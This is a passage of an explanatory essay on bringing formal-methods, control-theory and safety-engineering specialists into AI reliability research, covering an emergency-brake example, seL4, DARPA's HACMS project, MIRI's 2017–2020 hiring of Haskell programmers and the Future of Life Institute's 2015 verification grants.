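# Expertise from outside machine learning in AI reliability research: formal methods, probabilistic programming and the recruitment of their specialists

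## What the specialists do and why AI reliability research wants them

AI reliability researchers try to show that an AI system, or software built with or around it, behaves as intended, including in rare and unforeseen conditions. They look for stronger evidence than a passed test. Their work overlaps with AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most people who build AI systems were trained in machine learning, which involves fitting a program's behaviour to data. That training rarely covers how to prove something about a program, or how to argue to a regulator that a machine is safe enough to use. People who can do these things mostly come from other fields, above all formal methods, but also probabilistic programming, control theory, safety engineering and mathematical logic. Since about 2013, several research institutes and funders have tried to bring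 them into AI safety.

### The tools of formal methods

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing systems precisely and proving facts about them. A project starts with a formal specification, a statement in a logical language of what the system must or must not do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification has to state that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns an empty list would qualify. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers, which for the sorting program means every list, whatever its length.

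The tools differ mainly in how much of the proof a person has to write. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user writes the proof and the software checks each step. For example, to show that reversing a list twice gives back the original, the user proves it for the empty list, then proves that if it holds for some list, it still holds after adding one item. The software rejects the proof if either part has a gap. People who write and maintain such proofs about software or hardware are called proof engineers.

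In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a machine with a finite number of states, and a program explores every state the machine can reach, so no one has to write a proof by hand. For the traffic lights at a crossing, the program either confirms that the two roads never have a green light at the same time or returns a sequence of steps that leads to both being green. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula and searches for values that make it true. Given the formula "x is a whole number above 3, y is a whole number above 2, and x + y = 5", it reports that no such values exist. Verification tools use SMT solvers to search for an input that makes a program violate a given requirement. If no such input exists, the program meets that requirement.

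### One emergency brake, five specialists

A car's automatic emergency brake uses a camera to film the road, a neural network to classify what is in the picture, and a controller to work the brakes. Engineers call this a cyber-physical system because its software responds to a physical process. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a standard for such brakes in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

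A machine-learning engineer would meet that requirement with a trained network and its test scores. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator, and its network is a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. On simulated images held out of training, the network scored 96.1% for detecting pedestrians within 80 metres, against a target of 93%. It also raised false alarms on 0.21% of images, twice the permitted 0.1%, so the team added a second network that rejects anything unlike the training images. False alarms fell to 0.015%, but missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% limit. Whether that was a good exchange depends on what happens on the road after a miss or a false alarm, which test scores don't measure.

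A verification researcher begins by turning the requirement into logic. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, did this for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Their specification is $\Box\,(d > 5)$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres and the box means "at every moment". They then needed a model of the whole loop. The car's motion and braking rule are simple to write down. The controller computes the time left before a collision and a warning index that compares the remaining distance with the braking distance. It brakes lightly if one of these crosses its threshold and fully if both do. But nobody can write a usable equation for the perception network's output on every possible street scene, so they replaced the network with a table of detection probabilities, one for each band of distance.

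They filled the table from 500 simulated drives, which yielded 181,000 data points. Because a finite sample leaves every probability uncertain, each entry is a range. They widened the ranges further, because the detection rate also changes within a band. PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, then computed the lowest and highest probability that the specification holds. As a check they ran the brake itself 500 times in the simulator, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and it crashed 330 times. Their computed ranges contained the measured safety rate at every band width they tried, while an older method that ignored sampling error missed it every time. The verification was sound, in other words, and the brake was terrible. (Other researchers work on the network directly and prove that its outputs stay within stated limits for a whole region of inputs, which is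 neural network verification.)

Control theorists study whether feedback brings a system to a wanted state and keeps it there despite disturbances, a property they call stability. For the brake the wanted state is a standstill short of the obstacle, and a simple version of the argument fits in a few lines. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. Define the margin

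$$m = d - 5 - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

During full braking, the distance $d$ shrinks by $v$ metres per second. The stopping distance $v^2/2a$ shrinks at the same rate, because its derivative is $v \cdot (-a)/a = -v$. So the margin $m$ stays constant, and a car that starts braking with a positive margin stops with $m$ metres more than the required five, whatever its initial speed.

Cleaveland and colleagues' check uses a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. If a hard stop on a dry road gives a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 25 metres and the margin is 20 metres. The margin shrinks by 20 metres every second until the brakes engage, so the camera can miss the obstacle for just under one second. A full argument would also have to cover the switching between light and full braking, since a rule with thresholds can flip back and forth between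 them and lengthen the stop.

A probabilistic programmer can help estimate how often a camera running at ten frames per second misses an object for a full second, or ten frames in a row. Probabilistic programming means writing a statistical model as a program that general algorithms can use to draw inferences from data. A short program can encode the assumption that misses become more common with distance and in bad light, and the algorithm then estimates from labelled images how much more common they become and how uncertain that estimate is.

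A good model of sensor error explicitly represents the causes that errors share. If the network misses one frame in ten and the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If the misses share a cause, such as fog, ten in a row may be almost as likely as one. Verification researchers have partly modeled such causes without probabilistic programs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) builds a separate error model for each environment condition and bounds the error probability of the whole system however the conditions vary.

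A safety engineer works out what can go wrong and who could get hurt, and usually produces a hazard analysis and a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hazard analysis for SMIRK identified two dangers. The car may miss a pedestrian, which can kill, though the driver can still brake. Or the car may brake for a "ghost", which the driver has almost no way to counteract. The specification $\Box\,(d > 5)$ covers only the missed obstacle, so a car that stops dead on an empty motorway satisfies it. Truck drivers have complained of emergency brakes set off by the shadow of an overpass, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-news report from November 2026. Borg and colleagues covered both dangers by requiring the car to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

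Their safety case has 34 parts and covers only a car driving in clear daytime weather on a rural road with at most one pedestrian. They tested 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position and speed, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 tests. In both, the network had detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame, so a higher detection score would not have prevented the collision. In one, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away and the car barely slowed before the impact.

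A proof can be part of the evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement and field data. The paper also explains why safety engineers cannot simply carry over their methods from aviation or rail. In classical hazard analysis, engineers start from a design with known parts and work out how each can fail. But the developers of a large AI model discover many of its capabilities only after training, and a supplier may change the model after the safety case is finished.

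### What a clean test run shows and what a proof shows

Suppose a team runs 10,000 independent tests on the brake and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 0.0003$. The team can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the brake fails in at most about 3 of every 10,000 situations like the tested ones. In general, $n$ tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

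Over a million real emergencies, the bound still allows for 300 failures. To lower it to one in 100 million, the team would need 300 million clean tests, and it would have to start counting again after retraining the network. Independent tests are also hard to get, since 10,000 successive frames of one video are far from equivalent to 10,000 separate tests. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so results from dry roads don't support any conclusion about icy ones.

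A proof has a different weakness, in that its assumptions may not hold. The margin argument above covers every speed and distance that leave a positive margin, so further tests could not strengthen it, but it takes the braking rate $a$ as given. If ice cuts that rate from 8 to 2, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 25 metres to 100, and the car hits the obstacle. The theorem is still true for a car that brakes at 8, but the specification left out the state of the road. Regulators make mistakes of this kind too. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in its own standard's test for an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road.

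The contrast is less clear for systems with neural networks, because part of the proof rests on data. In Cleaveland and colleagues' method, a distance band with 10,000 images and no misses would still have an upper bound on its miss rate of about 3 in 10,000 at best. The proof extends what the data support to the behaviour of the whole car, but it cannot correct for a small or unrepresentative sample. Their sample came from one simulator with one obstacle, a red Toyota Prius.

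### The argument over where the money should go

The computer scientist Jeannette Wing gives the main reason for looking outside machine learning in *Trustworthy AI*, a review article that calls for a long-term research programme on the subject. She points out that formal verification already works on ordinary software and hardware. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use it, and at Microsoft it exposed bugs in device drivers when those drivers caused a significant share of Windows crashes. AI systems could benefit from the same scrutiny, but they also "raise the bar" for formal methods, and most of her article explains how.

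In traditional verification, the verifier shows $M \models P$, meaning that the system $M$ satisfies the property $P$. For example, $M$ might be a program whose parts run at the same time, and $P$ the property that they never block each other forever. The verifier often adds an explicit description of the system's surroundings, $E$, and shows $E, M \models P$. AI safety researchers now tend to call such a description a world model when it is used to predict the effects of a system's actions. For a machine-learned model, Wing proposes $D, M \models P$, where $D$ stands for the data, including data the model has not yet processed.

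Neural networks are harder to verify than traditional software for two reasons. First, a network computes with real numbers and its outputs carry probabilities, while many verification tools were developed for discrete logic. Checking properties such as fairness or robustness to small changes in an image also requires the mathematics of continuous quantities. Second, no person wrote the network's internal rules, so there is no readable source code to start from.

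The other is the role of data. A traditional property holds for all inputs, but nobody expects a vision system to work on every conceivable image, only on those that the world produces. Someone has to specify which those are. Wing suggests probabilistic programming languages as a possible starting point, but she recognizes that this could be circular, since the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones that went into building the model. She proposes either checking the description of the data by separate statistical means, or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. She also concedes that "verification of AI systems will be limited to what can be formalized". Notes compiled by three other people suggest that Wing (2025) was still making the same argument in a lecture also titled *Trustworthy AI*.

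One can accept all of this and still think the money should go to better training and testing. In 2022, Borg and colleagues chose testing over formal verification for their network, judging testing "substantially more mature" for networks of that kind. Newer evidence on brakes supports the same view. Cleaveland and colleagues' car crashed in about two runs out of three, and 500 plain runs were enough to show how badly it performed. A theorem would not have prevented the crashes, though earlier detection might have.

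Cars on sale have a milder form of the same problem. Jacob reports in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that in the regulator's preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 instead of 2029 to meet the braking requirements, which SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* also reports. Ordinary track tests reveal these failures, and the likely fixes are better sensors, more night-time training data and more testing.

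This seems right for systems that still fail often. It gets weaker as failures become rare, because the $3/n$ arithmetic then makes each further improvement slower and more expensive to demonstrate. It is also weaker for the ordinary code around a network, such as the braking controller, where verification is an established technique. Wing lists testing, simulation and monitoring during use among the approaches that researchers should combine with proof. Funders should still take her argument into account, because if the tools built for discrete programs do not transfer to networks as they stand, a proof engineer who joins an AI project will need time to learn statistics, and probably a machine-learning colleague, before proving anything useful about the network itself.

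## Verified software and MIRI's recruitment of its makers, 2009 to 2020

For decades, formal methods researchers promised software without exploitable bugs but could deliver only programs too simple to be of much use. That began to change in 2009, when a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a machine-checked proof about a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, manages memory and passes messages between programs, so a single bug in it can expose everything that runs on top.

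### What the seL4 proof covered and what it cost

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification stated what each request to the kernel may do, without saying how. A prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, defined the data structures and algorithms, and a translator turned it into input for the proof assistant Isabelle. The third level was the C code that runs. The team then proved that the prototype does only what the specification allows and that the C code does only what the prototype allows, so the C code also conforms to the specification. The proofs also show that no program running on the kernel can make it crash, loop endlessly or make stray memory accesses.

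The verified part of seL4 is 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof and nine into tools and libraries that the team had to build first. Counting only the 11 person-years of proof work, each person verified about 680 lines a year, or roughly three per working day.

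Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had turned up 16 defects in the code. Work on the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The work doesn't end when the proof is finished. The team needed less than a week to adjust the proof for a simple new system call. Support for interrupts and for the processor's memory tables took a few months to build and then one and a half to two person-years to re-verify, because the new code had to preserve facts that the rest of the proof relied on. Someone who understands the proof therefore has to stay with the project for as long as the code keeps changing.

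In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and its proof left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's binary code behaves as its C code specifies, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. By 2017 the proof had grown to about 480,000 lines, and additions like these probably account for much of the growth.

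### Hackers against a verified helicopter

A proof about a kernel doesn't make a vehicle secure, since most of a vehicle's software lies outside the kernel. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took on that larger problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, managed by the programming-language researcher Kathleen Fisher. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), DARPA funded it partly because seL4 existed.

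The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. For aircraft, they developed their methods on a small open-source quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Before the researchers changed anything, a "red team" of professional penetration testers spent six weeks with each vehicle, with access to all its documents and source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves.

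In the first phase, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in Ivory, a small language embedded in Haskell that restricts what programmers can write so that the resulting C code cannot misuse memory. They proved that the whole system has no memory errors, drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. An attacker with a jammer can still stop messages from arriving. After 16 months the red team got another six weeks, again with full access to the source code, and failed to break in. A penetration tester at DARPA called the result probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

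This software had about 80,000 lines, more than ten times the verified part of seL4, and took a fraction of the time. The difference is mainly in what the researchers proved. Proving that a program never misuses memory is a much weaker result than proving that it does exactly what its specification says, and a well-designed language can guarantee memory safety with almost no extra work. Facebook's tool INFER checks for even less. It can check a change to the company's mobile apps in under ten minutes, but it looks only for null-pointer errors and resource leaks.

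The second phase tested the more realistic case in which rewriting all the software is impractical. The quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two isolated partitions. One held the verified code, which handled all communication with the ground, and the other held Linux and an ordinary, unverified camera application. This time the red team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They attacked during a flight and wrecked the camera application, but they never got out of the partition, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

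In the last phase, the researchers added a geofence, a verified monitor that overrides all other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. Neither a camera with preinstalled malware nor a disloyal maintenance worker could make the helicopter leave that area.

A failed attack does not prove that a system is secure, but this test was demanding because the same kind of team had broken into every vehicle at the start. Its scope was narrow, since the first two rounds excluded attacks that needed physical access and the programme assumed throughout that the hardware was sound. The published account also comes from people who ran or oversaw the programme at DARPA.

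The HACMS quadcopter could fly without its camera application, whereas a car's automatic emergency brake needs its camera. Partitions like those in HACMS would stop a hacked perception network from corrupting the braking controller, but they do nothing about a network that is working normally and fails to see a pedestrian.

### Why proof engineers were scarce

Few people could do this work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study's estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. The strongest guarantees still required skills that people usually learned during a doctorate, and universities had only begun to teach proof assistants to undergraduates.

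Demand for verified software was also weak, which helps explain why so few people trained to make it. Fisher told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an interview that security adds nothing a customer can see "beyond ensuring something works the way it is supposed to". Companies treated security as a cost, and for most products they could sell flawed software without paying for the damage. Most of the work was therefore in universities and government-funded projects.

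The effort a proof takes also depends heavily on what has to be proved. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years, far less than seL4, although both are good enough for practical use. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler's specification is short, since the compiled program only has to do what the source program specifies. CompCert also works in more than ten passes, so its author, Xavier Leroy, could prove each one correct separately. A microkernel has no short specification, and its parts depend on one another.

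CompCert also provides an unusually clean check on whether proofs prevent bugs. The programming-language researcher John Regehr and his colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The bugs they found in CompCert were in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. After using six years of processor time, they had found no case of the verified middle part producing wrong code.

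Both projects support Fisher and colleagues' advice not to verify existing code. Often only the programmer knows many of the facts that make a program correct, and a verifier who arrives later has to rediscover them. Programmers who know that a proof is coming also choose the version of the code that is easier to prove. A company that wants a verified product therefore has to employ a proof engineer from the first design meeting through maintenance, not just for the last two months of development.

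### What the specialists told MIRI

MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make future general-purpose AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. In 2013 and 2014 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed outside researchers, several of whom built or studied verified systems. He wanted to learn which of their methods might work for machines far more capable and autonomous than a quadcopter.

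Fisher's main suggestion was a simplex architecture, in which an intelligent system does the work and a simple monitor watches whether it stays inside a safe range of behaviour. If the system is about to leave that range, the monitor hands control to a basic backup system. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which she considered feasible at the time, but not the intelligent system.

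In the braking example, a neural network could drive the car while a monitor tracks the margin $m$ between the distance left and the distance needed to stop. When $m$ gets close to zero, the monitor applies the brakes. The HACMS geofence uses the same principle, and it works well because an aircraft can measure its own position. The car's monitor has to measure the distance to the pedestrian, which is harder. If that distance comes from the camera network used for driving, the monitor will miss the same people the driving system misses. For an AI system that writes software or gives advice, it's not even clear what the safe range would be or how to measure it.

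Johann Schumann, who worked on software reliability at NASA's Ames Research Center, described to MIRI how a small verified program can check each answer of a complicated, unverified one, so that the larger program doesn't have to be trusted. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. Schumann's group used this approach for aerospace software. One program generated the code, another searched for a proof that the code was safe, and a small proof checker checked the proof. The approach carries over to AI fairly directly, because a proof can be checked the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. It became much more important once AI systems made proofs easier to produce in 2025 and 2026.

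But the checker can only compare an answer with a specification, and Schumann expected a specification of any reasonably complex program to have at least as many bugs as the code. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very probably contains a mistake. He also pointed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. Researchers had studied the aircraft's collision-avoidance system in detail with formal methods, but the pilots received conflicting instructions from it and from air traffic control. He considered predicting human behaviour in such mixed systems a big unsolved problem.

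In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser asked how one might formalize the requirement that a self-driving car never injure a pedestrian. Vassev, a researcher at the University of Limerick who had worked with NASA, proposed listing the dangerous situations and attaching a rule to each, such as slowing to 20 miles per hour near a school, rather than formalizing the requirement as a whole. He said engineers can formalize whatever they can measure or express as a function, but not ethics or feelings. His approach covers only the situations someone thought of, and AI reliability researchers worry most about the ones no one foresaw.

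Muehlhauser also asked his guests how much safety formal methods add. Vassev's intuition was that they might help engineers build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee", but he did not say what the percentage measured. Schumann believed the gain was substantial but knew of no empirical test, and thought one would be very hard to run without bias. The HACMS attacks later provided some evidence, but only about security against hackers.

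### Two cultures of system safety

Muehlhauser told Vassev that he had noticed two cultures among AI researchers. People in the first stress that formal methods can handle only limited systems, and they advise developers to build a working system with the usual methods and make it safe towards the end. People in the second think that strong guarantees are generally possible only if engineers design a system for safety from the start. He placed most machine-learning researchers in the first culture, and Fisher and others who work on safety-critical systems in the second.

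Vassev thought each culture had its place, depending on how much safety matters in the system, but said he leaned towards the second. Fisher's experience with existing code also favours the second. She agreed with Muehlhauser that this way of working is slower, because many design choices in a verifiably safe system have to wait for earlier ones, so extra staff speed it up less. Engineers building a system for choosing web advertisements, by contrast, can assemble it from code that different people wrote at the same time. Fisher also said that research on what systems can do tends to run ahead of research on securing them, because nobody asks how to secure a capability before someone has shown that it is possible.

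The second phase of HACMS makes the division look less absolute. The researchers kept an unverified Linux system, which someone from Muehlhauser's first culture might well have built, and surrounded it with verified parts. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. It is a good compromise as long as the unverified part can fail without doing harm, which is doubtful when that part is a neural network that makes the decisions.

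MIRI drew a more radical conclusion and, a few years later, tried to find a new basis for AI. The interviews brought it no recruits. Muehlhauser asked these three about methods and research priorities and offered none of them a job. As far as is publicly known, neither Vassev nor Schumann moved into AI safety afterwards. Fisher later became head of ARIA, a British research funder with a programme on mathematical assurance for AI, but no evidence links this to her conversation with MIRI.

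### Ten researchers in two years

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of systems that have to reason about a world they are part of. That work suited only an unusual kind of mathematician. At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors that it wanted to try out new ideas in working software and planned to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. Experience with machine learning was a plus. MIRI's first engineers included Jesse Liptrap, a former Google employee with a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, previously the lead architect at a search startup.

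By November 2018, MIRI was looking for a different kind of recruit. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, asked in *2018 Update* for people who naturally think in mathematics or code and said that they needed neither a doctorate nor a background in machine learning. MIRI now wrote much of its code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

In Haskell, a programmer builds a program mostly from functions that, like those in mathematics, always return the same output for the same input, which makes the program easier to reason about. The compiler assigns each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and rejects a program whose types don't fit together. Type theory is the mathematics behind such rules. In its stronger forms, a type can express a whole specification, such as that a function sorts any list correctly, and a program that passes the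 type check comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The proof assistants Lean and Rocq work this way. Haskell's everyday types are weaker, but a Haskell programmer has less to unlearn than most when moving to a proof assistant.

Soares gave several reasons for the change. MIRI expected that AI built with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, would remain too opaque to make safe. It was therefore looking for a different basis for optimization that people could understand from the start, though Soares warned that the new methods were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". MIRI wanted abstractions that let researchers reason clearly about the software they were building, and Haskell suits that style of work. Engineers would also get quick answers to questions like "did my code type-check?" Finally, MIRI believed it had at last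 found work that good engineers from many backgrounds could help with.

He also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default. An insight into how to make AI understandable might also help someone make it more powerful, and he found that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. He admitted that the policy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the work deserved their help, and would give MIRI fewer chances to try out possible colleagues on shared projects.

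To meet candidates in person, MIRI ran eight workshops in 2018 called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, each lasting four and a half days, with all expenses paid. According to its review of that year, one participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organizations. MIRI also spent about $170,000 on nine interns and $54,000 on grants that let two people retrain for AI safety work.

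The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, who maintained a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers use. He joined in late 2018 with initial funding from Jaan Tallinn, a long-time MIRI donor, and MIRI used the announcement to appeal to other functional programmers. Kmett divided his time between recruiting and his own project, a programming language and tools for writing complex programs with known properties. This project was the closest that MIRI's hiring drive came to mainstream formal methods, but MIRI said the project was independent of its new research directions and not part of its core research.

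Hiring was slow at first. MIRI told donors during its 2018 fundraiser that it had added two research staff. By its annual review it had added three, and the review forecast six to eight by the end of 2019. One of its recruiters said in late 2019 that he had raised his standards for engineers. Much of the code relied on abstractions that helped programmers who understood them but held back others, and staff had to make many decisions without a manager.

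In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it was up eight research staff and that a ninth would start in February 2020, for a team of 20. The total included one person on a six-month trial. MIRI came close to its goal but spent much more than planned, around $6 million in 2019 compared with the $3.5 million it had expected in 2017. Some of the extra money went on raising some salaries and moving to a larger office, rather than on recruiting.

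MIRI recruited from the functional programming community, which overlaps with the one that produced seL4 and Ivory, but it apparently didn't attract proof engineers. None of the profiles of its new staff mentions a machine-checked proof about software or hardware. Evan Hubinger had designed Coconut, a functional programming language, and interned at OpenAI. Jeremy Schlatter had worked as an engineer at Google and OpenAI. Rafe Kennedy came from independent research on existential risk, and Seraphina Nix was about to graduate in mathematics.

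Some of the recruits also had earlier ties to AI safety. Kennedy already worked in the field. Tarleton, one of the first engineers, had attended a MIRI summer programme years before. Even Kmett described himself as a long-time silent reader of LessWrong, a web forum with close ties to MIRI. The hiring drive shows that a small nonprofit with enough money could hire sympathetic programmers. It offers much less evidence about whether MIRI could have recruited a verification specialist who had never thought about AI safety.

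### The end of the 2017 research programme

Growth was supposed to speed up the research, but it didn't speed it up enough. Soares was already disappointed with the pace in 2019, although he still felt that he was making steady progress. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported his judgement that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that MIRI was scaling back the work and looking for other approaches.

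Soares didn't know why the project had failed. He named mistakes in how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes. Each would mean something different for a later employer. If MIRI executed a good idea badly, a stronger or better-managed team of the same kind might succeed. If the theory was wrong, hiring more excellent programmers wouldn't have helped. MIRI published so little of the work that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the failure alone doesn't show that Haskell, type theory or the people who know them were the problem.

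The project also differed from successful verification work such as seL4, whose team could write down, however laboriously, how their program should behave. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody yet knew how to state the alignment problem precisely, and much of MIRI's effort went into trying to do so. The project's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether proof engineers can help with better-defined tasks, such as verifying the controller that runs alongside a neural network.

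Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that suited them particularly well, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others turned to different experiments. Any institute that hires specialists for a single research idea runs this risk, and secrecy increases it because people who leave have little to show their next employer.

Kmett also left and became head of software at Groq, which makes hardware for running AI systems. A staff directory entry, The Org's *Edward Kmett*, lists him as founder and chief technology officer of Positron AI since April 2023. MIRI kept its alignment research small in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. When it began to expand again, it was looking for communications specialists and researchers in technical governance (MIRI, 2024).

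## Verification researchers turn to neural networks, 2015 to 2023

MIRI asked programmers to leave their jobs and join its own research programme. Other funders paid verification researchers to study AI in the university departments where they already worked. This attracted specialists who had built well-known verification tools; MIRI's hiring drive apparently never attracted any. But most of these specialists chose to study aircraft, cars and small neural networks rather than the general-purpose AI that worried MIRI.

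### The Future of Life Institute's first grants

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and Elon Musk responded by donating $10 million.

The letter came with a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which included a section on verification. They cited seL4 as a sign that strong guarantees about real software were possible. AI would be harder to verify, they wrote, because a proof about ordinary software assumes a machine whose behaviour is fully known, while a robot works in surroundings that its designers know only in part. One option they suggested was to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has.

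Nearly 300 teams applied for grants and 37 received them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In its call for proposals, the institute had planned to award about $6 million, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in AI risk, added $1,186,000. The institute announced about $7 million in grants, though its later page *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million awarded.

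At least three grants went to specialists in verification or machine-checked proof. One, for $200,000, went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who had developed KeYmaera, a theorem prover for cyber-physical systems (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, 2016). The stopping-distance argument for the emergency brake is a small example of what such a tool can check. Platzer had already used it to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, "albeit with non-negligible effort". He wanted to reduce that effort so that more engineers would verify systems containing AI.

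Alex Aiken, a computer scientist at Stanford, received $100,813, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. He had noticed that AI software tends to "degrade gracefully" when it contains mistakes. A serious bug crashes a word processor, but a wrong formula in a learning program may only make it learn a little worse, and nobody can tell from the results whether the formula or the data is at fault. Aiken therefore proposed to write programs that update beliefs from evidence, and to prove that they obey the laws of probability. The project abstract, republished by the institute (2023), names four such algorithms. Each has its own notion of correctness and draws on a different area of mathematics, so the team also had to build a library of formal mathematics. Even if the project had fully succeeded, it would have verified only the learning code, which could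 still learn something false from bad data.

Ramana Kumar, who had worked on a verified compiler, took on a problem much closer to MIRI's, concerning an AI system that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to prove that the proof system they share is reliable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. The AI system therefore can't establish that its successor's proofs are reliable. Logicians had sketched partial solutions on paper. Kumar planned to implement them in a toy model, partly to interest developers of proof assistants in the problem.

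The institute also funded Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, who argued in his proposal that such proofs rest on assumptions about the world so unrealistic that they end up "not proving much at all". He wanted self-improving systems to make small, reversible changes and keep those that experience supports.

Platzer's and Aiken's grants together make up less than 5% of the $6.5 million. A few other grants went to closely related work, such as Stefano Ermon's project on probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, one of the best-known researchers in formal verification, received $69,000, but the money was for a one-day summit on AI and jobs, not for verification research.

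Grants of this size pay for perhaps one doctoral student for a few years, so they could redirect a laboratory's research but were unlikely to lead anyone to change jobs. Platzer and Aiken stayed in academia, but Kumar later worked on AI safety at DeepMind.

Platzer's side of the work did continue. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer argue that autonomous vehicles have become too complex to make safe through testing alone, and that proofs can rule out whole classes of errors before testing begins. A later system, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning, applies this approach to a program that learns by trial and error. Its developers describe the physics and the permitted actions in the logic that KeYmaera uses, and prove that the permitted actions keep the system safe. Whenever the learner proposes any other action, a guard replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. But the guard gets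 the positions of nearby objects from a trained object detector, so, like the emergency brake, it can't avoid objects the detector misses.

### Five obstacles to verified AI

The best-known statement of why AI is hard to verify began as a submission to a workshop on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon in June 2016. A revised version, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), starts from three inputs that also appear in Wing's formula: the system, its environment and the property to be proved. All three are hard to write down for an AI system. The tools that compute whether the property holds, and the way engineers design such systems, add further difficulties.

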